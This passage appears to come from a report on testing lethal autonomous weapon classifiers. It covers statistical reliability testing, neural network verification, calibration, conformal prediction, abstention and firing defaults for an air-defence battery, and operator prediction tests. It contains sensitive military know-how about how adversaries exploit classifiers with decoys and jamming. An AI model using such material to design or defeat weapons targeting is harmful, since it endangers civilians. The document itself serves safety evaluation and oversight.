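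Neither paper rules out testing a classifier to an error rate of 1 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli were concerned with failure rates below one in 10 million hours, and they classed anything worse than one failure in 1,000 hours as "low reliability". An air-defense battery that classifies 50 airliners an hour and mislabels 1 in 50,000 makes a mistake every 1,000 hours on average, which puts it at the edge of that class. But a government might want no more than one mistaken "hostile" label in ten million encounters with a nuclear-armed rival's aircraft. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30 million trials without such an error, and the rival won't provide its aircraft for testing.

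#### Faster tests

Testers could run the trials faster than real time. Butler and Finelli accept that this works for a system that receives inputs rarely and that testers can check quickly. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their one-in-a-billion target falls to 16 days. They did not think this helped with flight controls, which receive about ten or more inputs a second.

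The main limit on testing is the supply of independent, realistic tracks with known correct labels. A classifier can process recorded tracks very quickly, but replaying the same ones many times adds no evidence.

#### Prior evidence

Testers usually begin with some opinion of the system, which may come from simulations, software reviews and the records of similar systems. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a cautious way to use such evidence. The assessor states only how confident they are that the system has met a demanding design goal, and the method assumes the worst about everything they leave unstated.

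Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the battery's error rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 and wants to be 95% confident that it is no higher than 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of probability lies on error rates just above 1 in 1,000, because those are the hardest unacceptable rates to detect. The odds in favour of a good classifier start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Each clean trial multiplies the odds by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, so the assessor needs about 830 clean trials instead of 2,995.

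With only 10% confidence at the start, the same calculation requires about 5,700 trials. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. A standard analysis requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues' method requires 69 million miles with a strong prior belief and 476 million with a weak one.

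The person who chooses the starting confidence therefore largely decides how much testing a weapon needs, and a developer has an interest in choosing a high number. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of such confidence because developers often made strong claims for their methods with little evidence. By their formula, if a developer's last eight systems all met their requirements, the chance that the next one will is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%, and this assumes that the new system resembles the old ones. It would be sensible for someone independent of the developer to set the starting confidence before the tests, and to report the result with and without it.

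#### Two classifiers that must agree

A developer might instead add a second classifier and let the battery fire only if both label the contact hostile. If each mislabels 1 airliner in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same airliner 1 time in a million. But an airliner that one classifier mislabels is probably difficult for the other to classify too, and a misaligned radar would give both of them wrong data.

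Experiments on ordinary software support this concern. Butler and Finelli describe a study in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran a million inputs through them. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A second classifier may still be worth having, but testers need to measure how often both classifiers are wrong together. Showing that this happens at most once in a million trials takes about three million trials with no joint errors.

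#### Fixing errors

Testers could also fix each error as they find it, but this yields less and less over time, because common faults show up early and the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults during testing. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew almost 12-fold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew only about 3.6-fold.

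### What formal verification proves about a neural network

Formal verification proves mathematically that software has a certain property for every input in a defined set, instead of testing only some of them. For a neural network classifier, the property is usually that the label stays the same for all small changes to one particular input. For an image, the set might include every version in which no pixel's brightness differs from the original by more than 2 steps out of 255.

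Suppose a simple classifier calculates a score of 2*a* − *b* from two measurements and labels a contact hostile if the score is above 0.5. A contact with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3 scores 0.9. If each measurement can change by up to 0.05, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.55 − 0.35, or 0.75. This proves that the classifier labels every input in that range hostile, without anyone testing them one by one. If each measurement can change by up to 0.2, the score can fall to 0.3, so the classifier would not label every input hostile.

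Real networks are harder to verify because many of their units pass on positive values but turn negative ones into zero. If a unit's value could be positive or negative, the verification program may have to consider both cases. A network with 300 such units could have up to 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 10^90. Programs avoid checking most of them individually by calculating upper and lower limits on the network's output for whole groups of combinations, splitting a group only when its limits are too loose to settle the question.

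Current verification programs can handle fairly large image classifiers. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these programs, works on networks with millions of weights. The competition's test problems have included a network with about 138 million weights, but some of those problems allow changes to only a few pixels, so the number of weights is a poor guide to what a program can prove. Dong and colleagues name network size and the number of input values as the main limits on exact methods. A larger set of permitted changes also makes a proof harder.

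Even a successful proof provides little information about most ambiguous targets. A decoy, an airliner seen from a new angle and a jet in heavy rain all differ from the original data by far more than two brightness steps. The proof also doesn't show that the label is correct. If the classifier mistakes a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, verification may prove that it makes the same mistake for every similar track.

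When a signal is truly ambiguous, a constant label across similar inputs may be the wrong property to require. A P-8 patrol aircraft and a Boeing 737 airliner can produce almost identical tracks, so any classifier that separates them has to change its label somewhere between two very similar inputs. Requiring a constant label around both tracks would force the classifier to give them the same label, and the better label for both may be "unknown".

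A yes-or-no proof also doesn't measure how common the exceptions are. The property is false whether one nearby input in a billion changes the label or half of them do. Dong and colleagues therefore prefer to estimate the proportion of nearby inputs that a classifier gets wrong, which they can combine with the operational profile. This is again a statistical estimate, so it lacks the certainty of a proof.

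Proofs are more useful for the simpler software around the classifier. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) gives the example of a weapon that cannot fire while its turret is rotating. Engineers could also try to prove that the battery never launches at a contact labelled "unknown", or never fires more than two missiles without new permission. Those guarantees would hold however badly the classifier performed, as long as the real equipment matched the mathematical description.

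### When a test result expires

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of workshops, concluded that assurance is "context-dependent and not once and for all". A test result can stop being valid if the weapon or its surroundings change, or if an enemy adapts.

#### Updates and retraining

A software fix can create a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini argued that a developer can't simply carry over confidence from before the fix, and has to run the new version for a long time without failure. Formal proofs have the same weakness. Haugh and colleagues warn that any change to the system risks invalidating them. Retraining a neural network is a particularly large change because it can alter all the weights, and so affect how the network classifies contacts unrelated to the new training data.

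Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more driving is needed to test a new version of a car. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles needed to support the claim about fatal accidents. An assessor who is 99% confident that the new version is no less safe needs about 19 million more miles without a fatality. One who is only 80% confident needs about 170 million, which is more than the original car needed because strong confidence in the original's design reduced the testing it required.

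Recorded tracks can make retesting a classifier faster. Suppose testers have shown with 95% confidence that the old version mislabels at most 1 airliner in 50,000. They run both versions on 150,000 recorded airliner tracks that neither was trained on, and the labels always match. This shows, also with 95% confidence, that the versions disagree on at most 1 airliner in 50,000. Together, the two bounds show with at least 90% confidence that the new version mislabels at most 1 airliner in 25,000. The comparison takes hours instead of months, but it covers only the kinds of airliner and conditions in the recordings.

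Collecting new tracks is slower. If 500 airliners a day pass one battery, it needs 300 days to collect 150,000 tracks. Twenty batteries with separate traffic need 15 days, if the tracks are independent. At these rates, developers who issue a new version every week cannot collect enough new tracks to support a claim of 1 in 50,000 before the version changes again.

#### New enemy behaviour

Enemies can adapt faster than testers can evaluate a weapon. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided US artillery shell, hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Excalibur does not classify targets, so the drop shows only how quickly a measured success rate can become obsolete in a war.

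Press accounts describe Ukrainian drone makers changing radios and software within weeks in response to Russian jamming. They rarely explain what tests an updated target-recognition program must pass before units receive it. Fast updates may be the right choice when the old version has stopped working, but a quick fix for missed targets can increase false alarms, which soldiers at the front are less likely to notice.

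Porter, McAnally and colleagues recommend in *Trustworthy Autonomy* (2020) that testers measure this race by estimating how long an adversary takes to find a way to exploit the system and how long their own side takes to counter it. If the enemy needs two weeks to find an exploit and an update takes six, a single test score gives commanders a poor guide to how the weapon will perform next month.

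#### Sensor wear and retesting triggers

Sensors change without anyone editing the software. A radar may lose sensitivity as parts age, and a camera lens may get scratched in a sandstorm, so a calendar of annual tests can miss a fault that appears the week after one. A better plan combines regular tests with triggers:

| Trigger | What is now in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Any software update | Labels that used to be right | Compare both versions on recorded tracks and examine every difference |
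| Retraining | Error rates in all conditions | Repeat the main tests on data the developer has not seen |
| New decoy, jammer or tactic | Resistance to deception | Restrict the weapon and run new adversarial tests |
| Sensor repair, or a reading outside its normal range | The data the classifier receives | Check against known objects and retest near the limits of the required conditions |
| New area, season or mix of traffic | The operational profile | Recalculate the average error rate and test any new conditions |
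| Mistaken engagement or near miss | Possibly every unit with the same software | Suspend automatic firing on those units until testers find the cause |

Commanders can also watch for changes in how often the battery uses each label. Suppose it normally labels 10 of its 500 daily contacts "unknown" and one day labels 30. If contacts are independent, chance alone would produce 30 or more less than once in a million days. The cause might be harmless, such as an unusual flock of birds, but somebody should look into it before the battery fires automatically again.

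### What the weapon has to record

Testers need records that let them reconstruct what the classifier received and repeat its decision. For each contact, these should include:

- the exact version of the software and the network's weights
- the sensor data or track, the time, and the results of equipment checks
- the scores for every category, not only the winning label
- the firing threshold and traffic settings in force
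- what the operator saw and did, and when

The weapon should keep these records when it holds fire as well as when it shoots, because testers can't calculate an error rate from the failures alone. If there isn't room to store everything, a battery could keep full data for contacts near the threshold and a random sample of the rest.

Porter and colleagues recommend building data recording into autonomous systems from the start, along with a secure way to collect and share the results. They also want testers to have legal rights to the data and decision software, because companies' trade-secret claims have already prevented testers from examining the inner workings of several otherwise transparent systems.

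The same records would help a military introduce a weapon cautiously. Porter and colleagues compare this approach to training junior doctors. The military first fields the least risky function under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with the riskier ones. The battery, for example, could label contacts for a human crew while its software recorded every launch it would have ordered. This produces realistic evidence without any wrong engagements, but it does not show how an enemy would behave towards a battery that fires by itself.

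### Testing and oversight in the United States

US testing policy has called for more evidence about autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon has shrunk its central office for overseeing weapons tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size, and to end its contractor support. Congress created the office in 1983 to oversee realistic testing of major weapons independently of the people who buy them. Hegseth wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

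The cut mainly reduces the number of independent specialists who can question a result. It does not halve the number of trials, because the armed services run most operational tests themselves. The specialists can ask, for example, whether the trials were correlated, whether the test tracks matched the operational profile, or who chose the starting confidence. These questions need more attention for a learned classifier than for an artillery shell.

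The Pentagon has been reorganising how it buys and fields these systems. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 Hegseth ordered a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. The November memo on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command sets dates for creating robotics careers, discussing new purchasing powers with Congress and nominating a commander. The milestones Vincent reported include none for testing. The memo tasks the command with adapting unmanned systems rapidly, so each adaptation will need a quick, independent retest to check whether earlier results still hold.

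## Making the system flag cases it cannot classify

Under the example requirement, the air defence battery has to label a contact "unknown", hold fire and alert the operator whenever it is outside its listed conditions. To do this, its software needs a signal that its label may be wrong. Engineers can produce this signal in four main ways: calibrated confidence, ensembles of classifiers, detection of unfamiliar inputs, and sets of possible labels.

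These methods catch different problems. A P-8 patrol aircraft that looks like an airliner is ambiguous but familiar, so a good classifier should give both "patrol aircraft" and "airliner" a substantial score. A drone of a type missing from the training data is unfamiliar, and the classifier may still label it an airliner with 99% confidence.

### Calibrated confidence

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort cases into bins by stated confidence, calculate the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of cases. Suppose a classifier labels 800 contacts with 95% confidence and is right about 93% of them, and labels 200 with 60% confidence and is right about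 50%. The gaps are 2 and 10 points, so the ECE is 3.6 points.

Neural networks are often overconfident. One simple correction is temperature scaling, which Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, describe. The network produces a raw number *z* for each category, and the probability of category *i* is

exp(*z*ᵢ / T) / Σ exp(*z*ₖ / T).

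Engineers choose the temperature T that best fits a held-out set of labelled cases. If the raw numbers are 4 for "hostile" and 0 for "civilian", a temperature of 1 gives a 98.2% probability of "hostile" and a temperature of 2 gives 88.1%. The label is the same, but a weapon with a firing threshold of 98% would fire at T = 1 but not at T = 2.

The correction is not guaranteed to work in new conditions, because T was fitted to the old ones. Corso and colleagues found that the calibration of classifiers for wildlife photographs, satellite images and cancer slides often got worse when conditions changed.

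Radar detectors have the same problem. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 71 hourly recordings from a coastal radar in China, taken over three days as the sea grew rougher and calmer. They trained eight detectors on one recording each, then used each detector's average confidence to estimate its error rate on the other 70. The estimates were off by an average of 32 percentage points when the detector only had to separate targets from sea clutter, and by 38 points with five categories. These averages give equal weight to recordings with low and high error rates. The estimates were least accurate where the detectors made the most mistakes, because the detectors could stay confident while wrong.

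Zang and colleagues did much better by comparing the detector's scores across all categories with the mix of labels in its training data. A refined version of this method was off by 2.2 points with two categories and 6.2 with five. Commanders could use such an estimate to suspend automatic fire when the sea gets rough, but it is far too coarse to check a limit of 1 in 50,000. Because the method uses the training mix as its reference, it would also probably count a real change in traffic, such as the start of a raid, as a rise in errors.

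Drone detectors that use thermal cameras can lose calibration too. Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*, measured a thermal detector's ECE at 0.021 on the videos they used for tuning and 0.082 on the test videos, although both sets came from the same collection. In the hardest videos, where the drone and its background were at similar temperatures, the ECE was at least 0.141 for every detector they tried.

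A low ECE can also hide the errors that matter most in a weapon. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on 9,900 contacts but labels another 100 "hostile" with 99% confidence and is right about only half of them. Those 100 contacts add about 0.005 to the ECE, yet a weapon with a firing threshold of 0.98 would fire at all of them. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) shows that ECE can stay small however large the risk from overconfidence is, and that standard calibration methods can leave risky confidence levels on real datasets. Testers should therefore check calibration separately for scores near and above the firing threshold. Some developers have done little work on calibration. For example, *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), which tests a radar-image network on twelve benchmarks, acknowledges that it addresses calibration only indirectly.

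### Ensembles and second sensors

An ensemble is a group of classifiers that label the same contact. Developers usually train several networks from different random starting weights and average their scores. If five networks give "hostile" scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.98, 0.35 and 0.90, the average is 0.84, and the weapon holds fire because one network's score is far below the others.

Ensembles aren't guaranteed to flag errors, because their networks can make the same mistakes, as can two classifiers that must agree. When they do, Zang and colleagues warn, counting disagreements underestimates the error rate. In the wildlife tests by Corso and colleagues, averaging several models improved accuracy and calibration but hardly affected the detection of unfamiliar inputs. They didn't test whether disagreement between the models would detect those inputs better.

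Comparing the outputs of several networks might help flag images that the system cannot classify. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, a study by US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks, identical except for their random starting weights, to recognise vehicles in simulated radar images. On real images from a much steeper angle than the training images, the networks' average accuracy per category ranged from 10.5% to 95.6%. Networks that differ this much must often disagree, and the disagreement would warn an operator that something was wrong. But the test had only 114 images of two vehicle types, and the study did not combine the networks into an ensemble.

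A second sensor can play the same part as a second network, but only if the software treats disagreement as a reason for doubt. Suttorp and colleagues combined a thermal camera with a colour camera. For each camera, a network produced an amount of evidence for "drone" and for "background", and the uncertainty was

2 / (total evidence + 2).

The uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.2 when the evidence totals 8. The system would report a drone only if the combined uncertainty was below a limit, and the researchers tried limits from 0.05 to 0.95. In the frames where the limit applied, the combined uncertainty peaked at 0.046, so the check did not stop any reports.

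In 16% to 22% of test frames, only one camera detected a drone. The system recorded no conflict in these frames because it treated a camera's failure to detect anything as no evidence either way. Using both cameras reduced missed drones to 5%, from 11% for the thermal camera and 15% for the colour camera. But the combined system also reported a drone in 31% of the frames that had none, compared with 11% and 6% for the single cameras. The test videos contained few empty frames, so these false alarms would barely lower an overall accuracy score. A designer more concerned about false alarms could count a camera's failure to detect anything as evidence against a drone, though the system would then miss more drones.

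### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The simplest way to detect an unfamiliar input is to flag any contact whose highest score is low. This fails if the classifier is confident about things it has never seen. Other methods look inside the network. Rainey and colleagues used one that works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and save the 256 numbers that its last hidden layer produces for each, rescaled to a standard length.
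2. Measure the distance from each image's set of numbers to its nearest neighbour among the others.
3. Set a threshold that 99% of these distances fall below.
4. Flag a new image if it is further than this from every training image.

This design fixes the share of familiar images that it flags by mistake at about 1%. It does not guarantee that the method will catch any given share of unfamiliar images, or that the flagged images are the ones the classifier gets wrong. The results for the network that did best on the real images used for tuning were:

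| Test images | Flagged | Right when flagged | Right when not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with added noise as in training | 1.6% | 74.4% | 96.4% |
| Simulated, without the noise | 90.6% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Real, at angles close to the training angles | 32.1% | 77.8% | 91.7% |
| Real, at a much steeper angle | 95.6% | 79.8% | 100% (5 images) |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | No correct label exists | None |
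| Random noise | 100% | No correct label exists | None |

The method easily rejected photographs and random noise, which an air defence radar is unlikely to produce. On simulated images without the noise, it flagged nine in ten, although the network classified almost all of them correctly. Another network was more accurate on the flagged images in this group (91.7%) than on those the method passed (83.2%). Rainey and colleagues concluded that their method is a poor proxy for whether the classifier can perform its task. The method still has some value, because among real images at familiar angles, flagged images were misclassified more than twice as often as those it passed.

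Unfamiliar-input detection can also miss ambiguous and deceptive targets. If the training data include both P-8s and airliners, the system will not flag a track that fits both, because the track is close to examples in the training data. It can miss a good decoy for the same reason, since the decoy is designed to produce data close to those of the real bomber.

### Sets of possible labels

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain how to add it to any trained classifier. With 999 calibration cases and a 5% error target, the steps are:

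1. Collect 999 labelled contacts that the classifier did not see in training.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the classifier's number for the true label. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as the cut-off. (For *n* cases and an error target α, the rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)
4. For a new contact, work out the score that each possible label would have, and include every label that scores at or below the cut-off.

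Suppose the cut-off is 0.90, so a label enters the set if the classifier gives it at least 0.10. A contact with 0.95 for "hostile", 0.03 for "airliner" and 0.02 for "decoy" gets the set {hostile}. A contact with 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 for the same labels gets {hostile, airliner}, and the battery passes it to the operator.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true label at least 95% of the time on average if new contacts come from the same source as the calibration contacts. Under that condition, when the score of a new contact's true label is ranked with the 999 calibration scores, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places, and 950 of those places are within the cut-off.

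This argument also works for a bad classifier, but the sets become large, and a set that contains every label is equivalent to "unknown". *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) notes that the sets sometimes include most or all of the possible labels.

#### What the average hides

The 95% is an average over all contacts, so the rate can be much lower for some kinds of contact. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for A and never for B, they meet a 90% target. Similarly, 95% of the battery's contacts might be easy and 5% ambiguous. Sets that always contained the right answer for the easy contacts and never for the ambiguous ones would meet the 95% target, but they would fail on the very contacts for which the battery needs them.

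The simple procedure above tends to do worse than its target on hard groups and better on easy ones. An alternative adds labels to the set, starting with the most likely, until the classifier's numbers for them add up to a cut-off. This tends to give hard cases larger sets. Testers can also calibrate each group separately, for example contacts with and without a transponder reply. But they can do this only for groups that the system can recognise, and no method can guarantee 95% for every kind of input.

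The guarantee also doesn't mean that 95% of {hostile} sets are right. If 10 of 10,000 tracks are hostile, up to 500 sets can leave out the true label without breaking the guarantee. If all 500 were {hostile} sets assigned to airliners, they would outnumber the correct {hostile} sets by at least 50 to 1.

Calibrating on airliners alone gives a more useful guarantee. With 49,999 airliner tracks and an error target of 1 in 50,000, the cut-off is the largest score among them. A battery that fires only when "airliner" is outside the set will then fire at no more than 1 in 50,000 airliners on average. This takes a third of the 150,000 tracks needed to show the same limit with 95% confidence, but the guarantee is weaker because the average also covers the luck of which tracks testers collect. About one collection in 20 would leave the battery with an error rate above 3 in 50,000. With fewer than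 49,999 tracks and the same error target, every set would include "airliner", so the battery would never fire.

#### Why distribution shift breaks the guarantee

In heavy rain, a classifier may give true labels lower numbers, which raises those labels' scores. If 30% of these scores exceed the old cut-off of 0.90, instead of 5%, the sets contain the true label only 70% of the time. The guarantee fails because it depends on a new contact's score being equally likely to fall at any rank among the old ones. The battery can't detect this from the scores because it doesn't know which label is true.

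The label sets may not get larger when the network faces unfamiliar scenes, so their size is not a dependable warning. In Shaya's radar experiment, sets containing only the network's top label would have met a 95% target for including the true vehicle type on the training scenes, but would have included it less than a quarter of the time in the new scenes.

Several repairs exist, each with its own condition:

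- Weighted conformal prediction counts calibration cases more heavily if they resemble the new inputs. It assumes that a given input still has the same chance of being hostile, which is false when the mix of aircraft changes between peace and war. In a partly simulated test in *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025), it fell short of its target as the shift grew.
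- *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method that keeps the target rate for a class of shifts that its users specify beforehand. An enemy's new jammer may not be in that class.
- Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalibrate with the classifier's own labels for the new data. This reduced the shortfall on handwritten digits and small photographs but made the sets larger.

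If nothing is known about the shift, the system needs labelled cases from the new conditions. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies how many. Airliners with known flight plans can provide such cases in peacetime, but hardly any attacking aircraft will have confirmed labels in the first hours of a war.

### Choosing when to abstain

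Abstention means that the system declines to classify a contact and either passes it to a human or holds fire. This can reduce the system's errors, but it also reduces coverage, the share of contacts that the system labels itself. The network in the table above correctly classified 87.2% of the real images at familiar angles. If it had abstained on every flagged image, its coverage would have dropped to 68% and its accuracy on the remaining images would have risen to 91.7%. It would have avoided 96 of its 172 errors but also lost 336 correct labels. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on what happens to the 432 flagged images.

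The earlier firing formula can be extended to include asking a human. Let L_ask be the average loss from asking, including the delay and the human's own mistakes. With *p* still the probability that the contact is a valid target, asking is better than both firing and holding when

L_ask / L_miss < *p* < 1 − L_ask / L_wrong.

Suppose a miss counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong engagement as a loss of 49. If an operator has time to check the contact properly and L_ask is 0.1, the battery should ask whenever *p* is between 10% and 99.8%, which includes some contacts above the firing threshold of 98%. If the operator has to hurry and L_ask rises to 0.5, the range shrinks to between 50% and 99%. When L_ask reaches 0.98, the range disappears and the battery may as well decide alone.

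The design must therefore account for the operator's time as well as the classifier. Suppose the battery sees 500 contacts a day and abstains on 5% of them, or about one an hour. One operator can easily radio each aircraft and look up its flight plan. But suppose 60 contacts arrive within ten minutes during a raid in heavy rain, and the battery abstains on 40% of them, or 24. If each takes a minute, the operator can deal with ten, and the software handles the other 14 in whatever way it is set to when nobody answers. Abstentions tend to come in bunches because one cause, such as rain or jamming, affects many contacts at once. Testers should measure how many cases arrive together in the worst conditions, as well as the average rate.

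### Holding fire or firing by default

When neither the system nor a human resolves a contact in time, the outcome depends on the weapon's firing rule. If the operator doesn't respond, a weapon that needs approval for each shot holds fire, while a supervised one fires. Two batteries with the same classifier and operator can therefore respond to the same ambiguous contact in opposite ways.

The formula for the firing threshold also applies to the default, except that *p* is now the probability that an unresolved contact is a target. With invented numbers:

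| Situation | Chance that an unresolved contact is a threat | Harm from a wrong shot (a miss = 1) | Firing threshold | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile raid on a ship, where everything else in the sky is a decoy | 70% | 0.2 | 17% | Fire |
| The same raid near an airliner route | 70% | 49 | 98% | Hold |
| Border crisis with patrols by a nuclear-armed rival | 5% | 10,000 | 99.99% | Hold |

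Commanders could easily overestimate the chance in the second column, because the mix of unresolved contacts can differ greatly from the mix of all contacts. Suppose 90 missiles attack an area where ten friendly jets are flying. The system correctly identifies 85 of the missiles but only two of the jets, because the others have faulty transponders. Missiles make up 90% of all contacts but only five of the 13 unresolved ones, or 38%. If the system fired on unresolved contacts by default, it would shoot at eight friendly jets to stop five missiles.

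The main argument against holding fire on ambiguous contacts is that an enemy can exploit it by making its missiles ambiguous, for example by jamming the radar. This is a serious risk for a ship that one missile could sink. But an enemy can also exploit a default of firing, by using decoys or provoking a shot at a harmless aircraft. In a crisis between nuclear-armed states, holding fire is usually safer. Commanders could switch the default to firing once a large attack is confirmed, but the person or software confirming the attack could also make a mistake.

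A default can also be hidden inside the software. When the system that Suttorp and colleagues built is uncertain, it reports that no drone is present. An operator would see the same display for an uncertain contact as for an empty sky, so the system in effect defaults to holding fire without an alert. A system that cannot classify a contact should instead show the operator an "unknown" label with a time limit for resolving it.

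The choice of default also determines which kind of miscalibration is more dangerous. Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, consider underconfident algorithms too cautious but likely to be safer than overconfident ones. This is true of a weapon that holds fire when it cannot classify a target. If the default is to fire, underconfidence leaves more airliners unclassified, and the weapon shoots at any that the operator doesn't review in time.

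## Testing whether operators can predict the classification

Even a battery that passes doubtful contacts to its operator will mislabel some contacts with high confidence and raise no alert. The operator can prevent those mistakes only by knowing which contacts the software tends to mislabel. Testers can measure this knowledge by showing operators a series of contacts, asking how the system will classify each one, and comparing their predictions with the system's actual classifications.

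Some critics of autonomous weapons already demand this ability in principle. In *Predictability & understanding technology*, a podcast from the campaign group Article 36, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) argue that users must be able to explain beforehand which external conditions will make a weapon use force. They don't expect users to understand the code. But they consider it inadequate for users to say only that a weapon that has learned to recognise tanks attacks things that look like tanks, and they suggest that a weapon its users can't explain better than this may be unacceptable.

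Operators can fail a prediction test even if they can fluently explain how a network classifies targets. They can also pass without being able to explain it, if they have learned from long experience how the network tends to classify them.

### How to run the test

Testers need recorded or simulated contacts that the operators have not seen before. For each contact, they:

1. show the operator the normal display without the system's label, for no longer than a real engagement would allow
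2. ask which label the operator expects, whether that label will be right, and whether the weapon will fire, hold or ask for help
3. run the system on the same contact and record what it does
4. keep the result from the operator until the whole test is over, because feedback after each contact would turn the test into training

The question about firing is separate because whether a "hostile" label leads to a shot also depends on the threshold and the mode. When the headquarters ordered Patriot launchers made ready in 2003 without intending them to fire, it misjudged the mode rather than the label.

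Researchers who study explanations of AI call this test forward simulation. They also use counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for a changed version of the input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the counterfactual test to language models. For the battery, testers might show an operator a descending aircraft that the software labelled hostile, and ask how the software would have labelled it if it had been climbing. Commanders ask similar questions in a crisis, such as what the battery would do if tomorrow's patrol came 10 km closer.

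The contacts should come from three groups, which testers score separately:

- familiar contacts, which are clear and resemble those in the system's earlier tests
- ambiguous contacts, which fit two or more categories
- contacts in untested conditions, such as a new kind of jamming

For ambiguous contacts, the most useful score is how often the operator correctly predicts the system's label. If a track fits both a P-8 patrol aircraft and an airliner, the operator can't know whether the label will be right, but may well know that the software labels every such track an airliner.

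### Scoring the predictions

Suppose an operator makes predictions about 200 contacts, of which the system mislabels 20. The operator predicts 30 errors, and 8 of them turn out to be real:

| | System wrong | System right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator predicted an error | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Operator predicted success | 12 | 158 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The operator in the example foresees 8 of the 20 errors, or 40%, and their predictions agree with the outcome in 166 cases, or 83%. Someone who always predicts success would foresee none of the errors but agree with the outcome in 90% of cases. The rate of agreement alone therefore doesn't show how well an operator can foresee errors.

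The 30 contacts the operator flagged included eight errors. Picking 30 at random would find three on average, so the operator has some ability to predict the system's errors. If the crew checks the flagged contacts by radio and always identifies them correctly, 12 errors remain among the other 170, a rate of 7.1% compared with 10% among all 200.

#### Sensitivity

A better single score is d′ ("d-prime"), the measure of sensitivity in signal detection theory. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes this theory as a basic framework for modelling people's sensitivity and response bias. Here, sensitivity is how well an operator can tell future errors from future successes, and bias is how readily the operator predicts an error.

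Imagine that every contact gives the operator some amount of doubt about the system. The doubt varies from contact to contact along a bell curve, and contacts that the system will get wrong cause more of it on average. The operator predicts an error whenever the doubt passes a personal cut-off. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(share of errors foreseen) − z(share of successes wrongly predicted to be errors),

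where z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion *p* of the curve below it. Here the shares are 8/20, or 0.40, and 22/180, or about 0.12. Their z values are −0.25 and −1.16, so d′ is about 0.9. A d′ of 0 means that the operator does no better than chance. With a d′ of 3 and the same share of needless warnings, the operator would foresee about 97% of the errors.

Suppose a more suspicious operator has the same d′ but predicts errors more often. This operator foresees 12 of the 20 errors but also gives 46 needless warnings. Agreement falls to 73%, although the operator understands the system just as well. This operator is more useful if a radio check takes ten seconds, but less useful if it takes two minutes in the middle of a raid. Testers should therefore report both shares as well as d′.

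Twenty errors are also too few for a precise result. The 95% interval for d′ in this example runs from about 0.3 to 1.5. With ten times as many contacts and the same shares, it would run from about 0.7 to 1.1.

#### Separate scores for each group

The same 200 predictions might divide like this:

| Group | Contacts | System errors | Errors predicted | Errors foreseen | Agreement | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
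| Familiar | 100 | 4 | 6 | 3 (75%) | 96% | 2.5 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 8 | 19 | 4 (50%) | 68% | 0.6 |
| Untested conditions | 40 | 8 | 5 | 1 (12.5%) | 72.5% | 0 |
| All | 200 | 20 | 30 | 8 (40%) | 83% | 0.9 |

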